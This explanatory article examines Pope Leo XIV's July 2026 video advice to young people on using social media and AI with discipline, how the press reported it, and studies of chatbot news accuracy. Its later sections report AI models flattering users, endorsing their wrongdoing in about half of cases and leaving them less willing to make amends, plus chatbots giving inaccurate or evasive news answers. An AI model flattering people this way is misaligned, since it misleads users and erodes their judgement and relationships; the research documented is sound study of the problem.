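# Pope Leo XIV's July 2026 call for AI to serve truth and human dignity, and for young people to use it with discipline

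## What the Pope said in late July 2026, to whom and where

On Sunday 26 July 2026 the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, released a short video in which Pope Leo XIV advised young people to use social media and artificial intelligence "in a moderate and disciplined way". He had made it for the Halleluya Festival, a Catholic youth festival in Fortaleza, on the coast of north-eastern Brazil, and the Holy See published the words as Leo XIV's *Video Message of the Holy Father* (2026). Around the same time press reports credited him with a wider demand, that AI must serve truth and human dignity. (Human dignity, in Catholic teaching, is the worth that every person has simply by being human, whatever they can do.)

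Leo himself advised young people, on camera, to use AI with discipline. The language closest to the call for AI to serve truth and human dignity is in two letters that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, his secretary of state, signed in his name. One went to a church seminar in Chile at the end of July, the other to a congress of Catholic media workers in Rwanda in early August.

Leo, born Robert Prevost in Chicago in 1955, belongs to the Augustinian order and spent many years in Peru as a missionary and then a bishop. He became the first pope from the United States in May 2025. The next month, he warned a conference on AI and ethics, held partly in the Vatican, that the technology could harm young people's intellectual, neurological and spiritual development. The Associated Press report of the warning, published by The Journal as *Pope Leo XIV flags AI impact on kids’ intellectual and spiritual development*,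 already described AI as one of his priorities.

### The message to the Halleluya Festival

The Shalom Catholic Community, a largely lay movement that began in Fortaleza, runs the festival. Catholic Culture's *Never lose your missionary zeal, Pope tells Brazilian Catholic youth* reports that the community held the first one in 1997 and that the 2026 edition ran from 22 to 26 July. It adds that Leo spoke in Portuguese and that the Vatican released the video on the closing day. *Papst warnt Jugendliche vor Scheinwelten von Sozialen Medien und KI*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, calls the event Latin America's largest religious music festival, with five days of music, dance, adoration and Masses, and puts attendance at around a million people a year.

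The message is about 570 words long in the Holy See's English version, and most of it is about mission and prayer. Leo opens by praising the festival for the confessions, conversions, and vocations to the priesthood and religious orders that have come from it. He tells his audience that their enthusiasm is infectious. He recalls the young people he met on his journeys and at the Jubilee of Youth, a gathering in Rome in the summer of 2025, and urges his listeners never to lose their "missionary zeal". By mission he means telling other people about Christ, which he says matters because "a life without Christ is a life without grace".

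He then warns that enthusiasm may wane once the music stops, and he recommends prayer, because a real relationship with God takes constancy and perseverance. He repeats a line from Benedict XVI's inaugural Mass in 2005, that Christ takes nothing away and gives everything. In sport, he adds, somebody always has to lose, but with Christ "we always triumph". He cites the saints as evidence, and technology comes into the message through one of them, Carlo Acutis, an Italian teenager with a gift for computers who died in 2006. Acutis, he says, shows young people how to keep Christ at the centre "even when using technology".

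Leo talks to the festival about AI only in the next sentence, which is 54 words long in English, a little under a tenth of the message. He advises his listeners to follow Acutis's example and use social media and artificial intelligence well, with moderation and discipline, because these tools "can plunge us into an unreal world" where fleeting things, mere appearances and deception push out "true values and what really matters". He then returns to mission, asking the Holy Spirit to make each listener a "living stone" in a city of peace, which he links to Saint Augustine's City of God, and gives his blessing.

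The sentence is mild. Leo tells young people to use AI tools and to use them well, not to give them up. He sets no time limit or minimum age and names no product. The word "can" makes the unreal world a risk rather than a certainty, and "us" includes Leo, who was seventy, among those at risk.

He also does not distinguish social media from AI. "Mere appearances" is a familiar complaint about social media feeds, and "deception" could cover anything from a filtered selfie to a fabricated video or a chatbot that passes for a friend. Leo does not specify which of these he had in mind or list the true values that the tools can displace, though the rest of the message suggests an answer. He has just spent a paragraph on constancy in prayer, so he probably means first the listener's relationship with God, and with it the missionary energy he is asking for. On that reading, the advice is part of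 a short sermon on perseverance, and he mentions the phone because it is one of the things that can weaken it.

Leo uses the word "truth" twice in the message, once to say that Christ reveals to people the truth about themselves and once to call him, in the words of John's Gospel, the Way, the Truth and the Life. He does not use the word "dignity".

The Halleluya video was one of three that Leo sent to gatherings of young people that weekend, according to The Catholic Sun's *Pope Leo to youth* (2026). The other two came out on 25 July. In one, for a diocesan youth day in Chota and Cutervo, Peru, Leo said that Jesus did not want his listeners to be "young couch potatoes", a phrase Pope Francis used in 2016, and that the Church needed their "holy rebelliousness", as Mares reports in *Pope Leo XIV to youth* (2026). The other, Leo XIV's *Video Message of the Holy Father* (2026), went to a meeting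 in Lamego, Portugal. It begins with Saint Paul's "Rejoice in the Lord always!" and applies it to family, school and parish. Alongside these messages, the advice on AI looks like one practical remark in a weekend of encouragement.

### Castel Gandolfo and the Angelus of 26 July

Castel Gandolfo is a small hill town south-east of Rome where popes have had a summer residence since the seventeenth century. Leo had several engagements there in July, including a lunch in the pontifical gardens on 11 July and a concert in the palace on 19 July, and the July bulletin of the Holy See Press Office (2026) records his greetings at both. By 26 July he was near the end of his summer holiday, according to *Pope Leo's Three Urgent Appeals in One Angelus* (del Castillo González, 2026).

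Reports of the advice to young people mentioned the town. Teraz.sk's *Pápež vyzýva mladých ľudí, aby používali AI disciplinovane* (2026), a Slovak agency story whose headline means "Pope calls on young people to use AI with discipline", places the pope at his residence there in its summary line. He was there when the video came out, but the Holy See's text gives no place of recording.

Leo spoke on another subject to the people who met him in person in Castel Gandolfo that Sunday. At noon he led the Angelus, the Sunday prayer that popes introduce with a short public address, in the town's Liberty Square. Leo XIV's *Angelus* (2026) discusses two parables from Matthew's Gospel, in which one man sells everything for a treasure in a field and another does the same for a pearl. Leo said that finding the Kingdom of God enlarges a life rather than limiting it, and that the call goes out to everyone,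 peasant or merchant. He contrasted that treasure with consumer culture, which he said was "constantly creating new needs only to sell us solutions that never satisfy". After the prayer he spoke about violence in the Holy Land and the wider Middle East, wildfires in France and Spain, and the Church's annual day for grandparents. He also greeted people taking part in the local peach festival, who had brought fruit from their harvest for him to bless.

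He did not mention AI. He used the word "dignity" when he appealed for a political solution in the Holy Land based on the equal dignity and rights of every person.

The Angelus still helps explain the video. Leo told his audience in Fortaleza that the tools can crowd out "what really matters", but he didn't define the phrase. In Castel Gandolfo on the same day, he spoke of learning "to grasp what truly matters", which he defined as a relationship with God that helps people live their relationships with one another more fully. In both messages he complains that something glittering and unsatisfying takes the place of something lasting, but the messages differ over who has to act. In the Angelus he describes a culture that manufactures needs in order to sell things, which is at least partly a complaint about the sellers, whereas in the festival message he speaks only to the users.

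### The encyclical and the two July summits

All of these texts build on an encyclical, a long teaching letter from a pope. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Latin for "magnificent humanity", is Leo XIV's first, and its subtitle says it is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, as Omnes (2026), a Catholic magazine, points out. *Rerum Novarum* was Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers in the industrial revolution, and the Church's modern social teaching, its body of doctrine on work, politics and the economy, starts from there. Leo XIV almost certainly chose the date for the parallel, since he had explained days after his election that he chose his name partly with Leo XIII in mind, and that AI was a reason.

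Leo spoke in person when the Vatican presented the encyclical in the Synod Hall on 25 May. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he thanks the speakers and tells one of the guests that he accepts, in the name of the Church, an invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". This fits his later explanation that the encyclical grew out of listening to people who work with AI, and also out of "troubling accounts of the potential misuses of algorithms" and of humans losing control in critical areas.

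He gave that account in a message to the AI for Good Global Summit, the United Nations' main annual event on AI. The UN's telecommunication agency organised the summit with other UN bodies and the Swiss government, and it met in Geneva from 7 to 10 July, as Mercy World (2026) reports. Parolin signed the message, and the Holy See released it on 8 July as Leo XIV's *Introductory Message to the Video Presentation of the Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). As its title indicates, the message introduced a video about the encyclical, for an audience of diplomats and engineers. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026) describes the message as renewing a call for dialogue about AI while acknowledging that serious concerns remain.

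The second July event was a meeting on AI and nuclear disarmament, held at Castel Gandolfo from 14 to 16 July. The Holy See Press Office bulletin for those three days lists only resignations and appointments, with no papal speech to the meeting. A week later Kathpress reported from Rome on a declaration on the same theme, which it described as inspired by the Pope. In it, 200 scientists, politicians and church representatives called for binding rules on AI and insisted that decisions about war and nuclear weapons remain with human beings. In the same month, Leo told teenagers to be disciplined with their phones while people around him pressed governments for rules on weapons. The two efforts are linked more by the encyclical's subject than by any common text.

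### The letters on truth and dignity

Apart from audiences and appointments, the Press Office's short list for the last third of July includes a letter to the heads of men's religious orders in the United States on 22 July, the videos and the Angelus of the weekend of 25 and 26 July, a greeting to a prayer gathering on 29 July, and a video with the prayer intention for August on 31 July. AI appears in none of these titles, and in only one other title that month, that of the Geneva message.

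The letter to Chile is not on the list. Parolin addressed it to Archbishop René Rebolledo, the president of the Chilean bishops' conference, for the Seventh International Seminar on Church Communication. The seminar brought communicators, academics and pastoral workers from across Latin America to the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile on 27 and 28 July. Its theme was the challenges of artificial intelligence, according to the organisers' notice, Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *VII Seminario Internacional Comunicaciones de Iglesia* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI* reported the letter on 29 July and linked to the bishops' conference's own copy.

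Parolin wrote that the Pope hoped for communication able to protect "the dignity of the human person" and to put every tool "at the service of truth and the common good". The letter contains all the parts of the reported demand but connects them differently. The tools are to serve truth and the common good, while protecting dignity is the task of the seminar's participants. The tools are also those of people who communicate for a living, many of them for the Church. Although AI is the seminar's theme, the letter names it only in the sentence after the quoted passage, in a prayer that the participants may face its challenges "with wisdom and responsibility".

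Two other men in Santiago came closer to the reported wording than the Pope did. Cardinal Fernando Chomalí, the city's archbishop, told the seminar that the encyclical "speaks above all about human dignity and truth". In his homily at the Mass that followed, he said he hoped AI would always remain at the service of human dignity. Archbishop Rebolledo called dignity the principle, the criterion and the ultimate goal of technological development. The Vatican News story, which survives in reprint as Davao Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), includes both men's remarks alongside the Pope's message, so a hurried reader could easily attribute the cardinal's sentence to the Pope.

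Leo linked truth and human dignity again a week later, in a message about digital communication. SIGNIS, the World Catholic Association for Communication, held its world congress in Kigali, Rwanda, from 3 to 8 August, its first in Africa. On 4 August Archbishop Arnaldo Catalán, the Pope's ambassador to Rwanda, read out the message, which Parolin had again signed. Vatican Media's *Pope* (2026) reports that it includes a passage from *Magnifica Humanitas* saying that online communication not only transmits information but also creates culture and shapes how people see the world. Leo hopes the congress will produce communication strategies and tools guided by truth and by respect for the dignity of every person. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* (2026) summarized the message in a headline, "Digital communication must serve truth and human dignity".

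The reported demand matches Leo's message to the World SIGNIS Congress word for word, except that it has "AI" in place of "digital communication". The reported wording may have arisen from the message, but the dates rule the message out as the source of anything that appeared in July. Atemanke writes in *Pope to World SIGNIS Congress* (2026) that Leo also warned against a culture of communication shaped more by algorithms than by human encounter. Paolo Ruffini, the head of the Vatican's communication department, gave the congress a fuller warning about AI in a separate recorded message. He said AI can calculate, sort information and imitate language, but cannot replace a wisdom that comes from freedom, experience and love.

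"AI must serve truth and human dignity" is therefore a fair paraphrase of what Leo's office was telling Catholic communicators that summer, but the evidence that it is a direct quotation is weak. The sentence does not appear in the Halleluya message, the Angelus, or the passages that news outlets quoted from either letter.

### How much authority a video message has

Catholics consider some papal statements more binding than others. Solemn definitions of doctrine rank highest. The Church regards them as infallible, and they are extremely rare; Pius XII made the last one in 1950. Encyclicals rank below them. They are not automatically infallible, but they are among the most authoritative things a pope writes, and Pius XII insisted that Catholics owe them assent. The many addresses, homilies, greetings and messages that a pope gives in an ordinary month rank lower still.

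In 1964 the Second Vatican Council taught in *Lumen Gentium*, its constitution on the Church, that Catholics can judge how strongly a pope means to teach by the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the point, and his manner of speaking. The Halleluya message was a video greeting, a routine form that carries little weight. The Holy See Press Office bulletin lists eight video messages for July alone, four of them to gatherings of young people. Leo's wording was also gentle. "I advise you" is counsel, so a young Catholic who spends every evening with a chatbot has ignored a pastor's advice without rejecting a doctrine. The message gains some weight from repetition, because Leo had been warning about AI and the young since June 2025 and had put the concern for the human person behind those warnings into an encyclical.

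Omnes put the reading time of its page on the encyclical at 132 minutes, compared with about four minutes for the video. The encyclical needs the length because it argues for why a person has a worth that no machine can take away, an argument that the advice to the festival crowd takes as given.

Parolin's letters are harder to classify because they are official and carry the Pope's name, but are not written in his voice. The Geneva message begins with "His Holiness Pope Leo XIV" extending his greetings, and in the Chilean letter "he" asks the Holy Spirit to guide the participants. This is the usual form for a greeting to a conference, and popes send a great many of them. The letters to Geneva and Kigali draw openly on *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is where a Catholic would have to look to learn how firmly Leo holds that technology should serve truth and dignity.

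## How the press reported it

Leo gave the Halleluya audience his advice on social media and AI in a single sentence. Of 13 headlines on his message from late July, three mentioned both, three mentioned only social media, four mentioned only AI and three mentioned neither. The sample includes one Slovak outlet and no Irish ones, and it omits the Italian agencies ANSA and AgenSIR and the Italian bishops' daily Avvenire. The stories are more alike than their headlines because most of them quote the same sentence.

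### Social media, AI or neither

Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, stayed closest to the text. In its Italian headline of 26 July, copied by the Italian aggregator Zazoom Social News in *Leone ai giovani* (2026), it told young people to use both tools "con moderazione e disciplina" (with moderation and discipline). In the summary below the headline, however, it wrote that the Pope was worried about the risks of "digital networks", a phrase that fits social media better than chatbots.

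Kathpress's headline that day also named both tools, but it turned the advice into a warning about "Scheinwelten" (illusory worlds). The agency reported that Leo described the dangers of uncontrolled use of networks and algorithms "mit eindringlichen Worten" (in urgent words). Leo did not mention algorithms, and the warning the agency quoted as evidence is the second half of a sentence in which he says "I advise you". The third headline to name both tools appeared a day later in La Tecnica della Scuola, an Italian paper for school staff. *Papa Leone ai giovani* called for moderate use and left out discipline.

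Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main business daily, led with Leo's warning to young people about social media, then quoted his whole sentence, which also mentioned AI. The aggregator Zazoom Social News carried a copy of the story in *Papa Leone ai giovani* (2026), with a short summary of its own that mentions social media but not AI.

A report by EFE, Spain's national news agency, also mentioned only social media in its headline, although its first sentence mentioned both social media and AI. The Dominican newspaper El Día published it as *El papa pide usar las redes sociales con prudencia* (2026). The online newspaper Il Difforme went a little further. According to Zazoom Social News' *Papa Leone XIV ai giovani* (2026), it put the words "Use social media wisely, they project an unreal world" in quotation marks, as if Leo had said them. Leo's similar remark was about both social media and AI, and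 he qualified it with "can".

Three of the four headlines that named only AI go back to one reporter, so they are weaker evidence of a second, equally broad reading of the message than they seem. Victoria Cardiel wrote the story in Spanish for the Catholic agency ACI Prensa, and its sister service EWTN News translated and adapted it under the headline "Pope Leo XIV: Use AI prudently because it can project 'an unreal world'". Catholic World Report in the United States, the Philippine news site Interaksyon and the Diocese of Saskatoon's news site in Canada reprinted the English version with that headline. On 27 July, the Archdiocese of Bogotá's newspaper, El Catolicismo, ran a nearly identical text in Spanish, *León XIV pide prudencia en el uso de la IA*. On 28 July, the Brazilian daily Gazeta do Povo published a Portuguese translation of the English version, Cardiel's *Papa Leão XIV alerta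 jovens sobre perigo da inteligência artificial* (2026). The articles under these headlines appeared in at least five countries and were probably all based on Cardiel's story.

The fourth came from Slovakia, where Teraz.sk's headline had the Pope calling on young people to use AI with discipline.

Cardiel's editors led with AI, while EFE's led with social media. Both stories mention Leo's encyclical on AI, so both newsrooms had the same reason to lead with that subject. Catholic readers had been hearing about *Magnifica Humanitas* for two months, and a Catholic agency may have seen the message as a follow-up to the encyclical. This explanation is a guess, and it does not account for the Slovak headline, which was written for a general audience.

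Three Catholic outlets put neither tool in the headline. Catholic Culture led with the call for missionary zeal on 27 July and quoted the message at length on mission, prayer and perseverance, but did not mention the advice on technology. That is defensible, since the message is mostly about other things, but it left out what most other newsrooms considered the news. The Austrian site kath.net translated the whole message in *Leo an brasilianische Jugendliche* (2026) and took its headline from the line about Carlo Acutis, the teenage saint whom Leo offered as a model. *Pope Leo XIV to South American youth* (Mares, 2026), written for the US Catholic agency OSV News, covered the weekend's messages to Brazil, Peru and Portugal together and led with "holy rebelliousness", a phrase from the message to Peru.

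| Outlet | Date | Headline, in English | Tools in headline | Brazil in headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican News | 26 July | Leo to young people: use social media and artificial intelligence with moderation and discipline | Both | No |
| Kathpress | 26 July | Pope warns young people about illusory worlds of social media and AI | Both | No |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | 26 July | Pope Leo to young people: watch out for social media, they project you into an unreal world | Social media | No |
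| El Día (EFE) | 26 July | The pope asks for prudent use of social media because they can project an unreal world | Social media | No |
| Il Difforme | 26 July | Pope Leo XIV to young people: "Use social media wisely, they project an unreal world" | Social media | No |
| La Tecnica della Scuola | 27 July | Pope Leo to young people: use social media and AI moderately, they project you into an unreal world and take the place of true values | Both | No |
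| El Catolicismo | 27 July | Leo XIV asks for prudence in the use of AI because it can project "an unreal world" | AI | No |
| kath.net | 27 July | Leo to Brazilian young people: "Let us be inspired by the example of Blessed Carlo Acutis" | Neither | Yes |
| Catholic Culture | 27 July | Never lose your missionary zeal, Pope tells Brazilian Catholic youth | Neither | Yes |
| EWTN News | by 28 July | Pope Leo XIV: Use AI prudently because it can project "an unreal world" | AI | No |
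| Gazeta do Povo | 28 July | Pope Leo XIV warns young people about danger of artificial intelligence | AI | No |
| OSV News | 28 July | Pope Leo XIV to South American youth: The Church "needs your holy rebelliousness" | Neither | "South American" |
| Teraz.sk | late July | Pope calls on young people to use AI with discipline | AI | No |

Whenever a headline named both tools, social media came first, as it does in Leo's sentence.

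Only two headlines mentioned that Leo was addressing Brazilians, and neither was about technology. The rest made a greeting to one festival look like an address to young people in general. Even the headline in Gazeta do Povo, a Brazilian newspaper, said only "jovens" (young people). The articles usually corrected this impression quickly. EFE named Fortaleza in its first sentence, and Kathpress mentioned Brazil in its second.

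### One sentence in three headlines

Leo XIV told young people to follow Acutis and use both tools well, with moderation and discipline, because the tools can plunge people into an unreal world.

Vatican News reported in its headline what Pope Leo wants young people to do, but not why. The headline includes both tools and both of his words for restraint, but leaves out the unreal world, Acutis and the word "well". Nothing in it is wrong, and not much more would fit in a headline.

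La Tecnica della Scuola also included the reason for Leo's advice in its headline, but changed it. It wrote that social media and AI "prendono il posto dei veri valori" (take the place of true values). Leo had said that the ephemeral, mere appearances and deception can do this, and a user may meet these through the tools. The paper blamed the tools themselves and dropped "can", which turned a risk into a regular effect. Its version is also not very coherent as advice, since telling people to use AI moderately is an odd response if it takes the place of true values whenever they use it.

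Gazeta do Povo's headline kept almost nothing of what Leo said. It left out social media, moderation, discipline, Acutis and the unreal world, and added the word "perigo" (danger). Readers could not tell from it that Leo had told his audience to use AI and to use it well. The article quoted his sentence in full, so the paper misled only those who read no further than the headline.

Leo spoke in Portuguese. ACI Prensa reported his words in Spanish, EWTN News translated the Spanish into English, and Gazeta do Povo translated the English back into Portuguese, although the Holy See had published his Portuguese text. The substance survived surprisingly well, and Gazeta do Povo's version still includes "usar bem" (use well), "moderada" (moderate) and "disciplinada" (disciplined).

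### What changed in translation

Translations of Leo's word "well" varied more than those of his references to moderation and discipline. Kathpress, kath.net, El Catolicismo and EWTN News all kept a plain equivalent when they quoted him. Il Sole 24 Ore and Il Difforme used "con saggezza" (with wisdom). EFE quoted him as saying "con prudencia" (with prudence), alongside "moderate" and "disciplined". EWTN News and El Catolicismo used prudence only in their own sentences and headlines.

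In Catholic moral teaching, prudence is the virtue of judging rightly what to do, which is close to using a thing well. Most newspaper readers will take it to mean caution, so they will miss the message's one positive instruction and think it is only about restraint. The extract at the top of kath.net's article also omits that instruction. The full translation includes "gut zu nutzen" (to use well), but the extract replaces those words with an ellipsis and keeps only "Maß und Disziplin" (moderation and discipline).

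The verb for what the tools do to people varies even more. The Holy See's English translation uses "plunge" and EWTN News uses "immerse". The Spanish reports use "sumergirnos" (submerge us), and the Italian ones use "proiettarci" (throw or project us). Kathpress uses "katapultieren" (catapult), and kath.net uses "entführen", which means "carry off" but is also the ordinary German word for "kidnap". All of these verbs, including the Holy See's, are translators' choices, so the verb alone does not show that Kathpress exaggerated.

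The Spanish and English headlines do not match the articles under them. According to the headlines, the tools can "project an unreal world", but in the quotations the user ends up inside that world. The headlines describe a problem of false content, which a careful reader might deal with by checking facts. Fact-checking does less about the problem Leo describes, which is that the user ends up in an unreal world.

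The coverage also contained two small mistakes. Kath.net calls Acutis "selig" (blessed, the rank below saint), although Leo had canonised him in September 2025 and the official text says "Saint". Cardiel's story credits John Paul II with Benedict XVI's line that Christ takes nothing away and gives everything, and El Catolicismo and Gazeta do Povo repeat the error. This mistake is understandable because Benedict was deliberately echoing John Paul II's "Do not be afraid!" of 1978 when he said it.

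### Did anyone merge the statements into one speech?

The Holy See Press Office published the festival video and the Angelus as separate items on 26 July. Vatican News and Il Sole 24 Ore could hardly have confused the two in the earliest reports, because Zazoom had copied those reports before Leo began the Angelus at noon.

Il Difforme published one article that afternoon covering both Leo's video for the festival in Brazil and his criticism of consumer society at the Angelus in Castel Gandolfo. It presented them as separate events and added that he was due back in the Vatican the next day. The headline is only about the video.

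A teaser on MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories, comes closest to merging the message with the Angelus. It places Il Sole 24 Ore's headline about social media directly above a sentence on the Pope's appeal for the Middle East "during the Angelus at Castel Gandolfo". Zazoom Social News shows the same teaser. Perhaps an editor added the Angelus to an article that was already online. Anyone who saw only the teaser would reasonably conclude that Leo had warned young people about social media from the square in Castel Gandolfo. Teraz.sk's summary line, which places him at his residence there, could leave a similar impression, and kath.net illustrated the message with an archive photograph of him in the town. None of this is false, but it makes it easy to assume that Leo delivered the message as a speech, which he did not.

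The weekend's messages to young people were easier to conflate. OSV News described them as three separate videos, but its headline presented a phrase Leo had used to young people in two Peruvian towns as addressed to "South American youth". ACI Stampa, ACI Prensa's Italian sister agency, ran one story on video messages to three events. Its headline was a call for young people never to stop being restless and to stay close to Jesus through prayer. The mention of restlessness comes from Leo's message to Lamego in Portugal, where he told his listeners not to be afraid of it. He did not use the word in his message to the Brazilians.

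The festival coverage did not include Leo's call for AI to serve truth and human dignity. The reports of 26 July could not have included it, because the call came in a letter to a church seminar in Chile that opened the next day. Cardiel's story, El Catolicismo's version and kath.net's translation also omit it. Catholic Culture covered the letter on 29 July, two days after its festival story, under the headline "Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI", which includes neither "truth" nor "dignity".

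## Truth: what it would mean for AI to serve it

Six months earlier, Leo had said something close to the reported demand in his own name. *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), dated 24 January, is his message for the sixtieth World Communications Day, the Church's annual day for the media. He ends it by calling communication "the deepest truth of humanity" and says that all technological innovation should be oriented towards that truth. The Australian Catholic article *Are We Still Listening* reports that when he later spoke about the day, he asked for communication that respects "the truth of the human person".

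Leo uses "truth" to mean more than accuracy. An engineer who hears that AI must serve truth will probably think of factual errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for an election. Leo complains about those errors too, but a company could make its AI accurate without doing what he asks.

### Four senses of the word

In the plainest sense, AI serves truth by being accurate. Leo writes that systems which present statistical probability as knowledge offer at best "approximations of the truth, which are sometimes outright delusions". He is describing language models, which build text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece and so can produce a sentence that is likely but false. Developers can test accuracy by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the errors.

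Disclosure is a separate matter from accuracy, because whether a person or a machine wrote a text doesn't determine whether it is true. Leo wants anything that AI has generated or manipulated to be clearly marked. He addresses this to media companies, which do the publishing, so developers control only part of it. A developer can test whether a chatbot says it is a machine when asked, or whether an image file keeps its marker after being cropped and reposted, but not whether a newspaper prints the label.

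Leo also worries about whether people still share a public reality. He says that algorithms built to maximise engagement sort people into bubbles of "easy consensus and easy outrage", and he calls information a public good. His reason, given in *Magnifica Humanitas* and repeated to the SIGNIS congress, is that online communication shapes how people see the world. A developer can check whether its own chatbot gives different people the same account of an event, though it can't test the shared reality of a whole society, which also depends on every other company, broadcaster and government. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, ran this kind of check on 11 AI tools, using 10 false pro-China claims. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in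 Mandarin. Ten claims is a small sample, but the result suggests that two people can ask the same question in two languages and get different facts.

The remaining sense of truth is religious. Leo told the Halleluya audience that Jesus reveals to human beings the truth about themselves, and in January he wrote that faces and voices are sacred because God created people in his image. The truth he means is that a person is someone God made for relationships with him and with others. Developers cannot test this claim or count a system's errors against it, whether or not they believe it. But it matters for design because it is why Leo objects to some products that are accurate and clearly labelled.

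### How accurate chatbots are about the news

About 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, while trust in news overall had fallen to 37%, its lowest since 2015, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes one of the largest tests of the answers those users get, though the test is now more than a year old. In May and June 2025, the EBU and 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries and 14 languages put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, added slant, and whether they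 separated opinion from fact.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of those answers were false. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, which was a significant problem in 31% of answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20%. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The rate for those three together was about a third.

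The rate of problems also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The figure for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was 40%, but that question has no agreed answer, so a journalist marking a reply to it is judging fairness as much as accuracy. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to treat their reporting better, but neither this nor the difficulty of marking contested questions excuses a wrong death toll.

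Errors like these can also make people trust the original news source less, even when it reported the story correctly. In separate BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

The assistants were already improving in 2025. In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37%. Newer tests suggest that chatbots have become fairly good at spotting lies. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that the US broadcaster and NewsGuard based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was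 why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots did better overall than the search engines. But rejecting a false premise is a different task from summarising a developing news story, so the result does not show how far the EBU's 45% has fallen.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three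 research teams, one common failure*, draws on other work and concludes more harshly that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor context and judgement.

A chatbot can also fail by not answering. In another NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal contains no false statement, so a test that counted only false statements would miss it. The EBU had the opposite worry about the assistants it tested. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and so seemed to answer whether or not they could do it well.

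### A chatbot that agrees with everything

A chatbot can pass an accuracy test and still tell its users whatever they want to hear, because much of what people discuss with it is not a matter of fact. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, no fact-checker could mark that reply false. Leo seems to have replies like this in mind when he complains that chatbots are excessively "affectionate".

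In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common such flattery is and what it does to people. They gave 11 models 11,587 queries and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than human respondents. The queries included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of these posts.

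The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that was flattering or not. After eight turns, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, a difference of roughly 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more.

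Another of the experiments suggests that disclosing the use of AI may not be enough to protect people from flattery. The researchers showed 801 people written replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Flattery influenced people's judgements, and the stated source made no significant difference to the size of the effect. This doesn't prove that labels have no effect, but it is poor support for relying on them.

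These results concern what people said they would do, not what they later did, and the average participant was 38, much older than most of Leo's festival audience. The models included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The Reddit verdicts come from strangers who heard one side of the story. Still, the effect appeared in all three experiments and was large in the two that used invented quarrels.

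Developers can test for flattery. The toolkit the EBU published with its news study lists sycophancy, the usual technical term for flattery, and an over-confident tone among the errors to look for. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire that divides flattery into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who used it had little trouble telling a bot built to flatter from one that was not. Their ratings of the two differed by more than two standard deviations on uncritical agreement but by less than half of one on excitement, so a cheerful manner is a poor guide to whether a chatbot flatters. Companies' incentives are a harder problem, because customers may like the flattery.

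### The "unreal world" argument

Leo told the Halleluya audience that social media and AI can plunge people into an unreal world, but he did not give the argument for this. His January message contains most of that argument, which is that the tools present a selected or invented picture, users take it for reality, and it displaces their real relationships and values.

He cites feeds that reward quick emotions and AI models that reproduce the prejudices in their data as evidence of selection, and fabricated faces, voices and events as evidence of invention. The obvious objection is that every medium selects. Editors choose front pages, preachers choose texts, and the lives of the saints that Leo recommends to teenagers tend to leave out uneventful years. A chatbot can also give its user a truer picture than they had before, for example by correcting a false story about a monastery.

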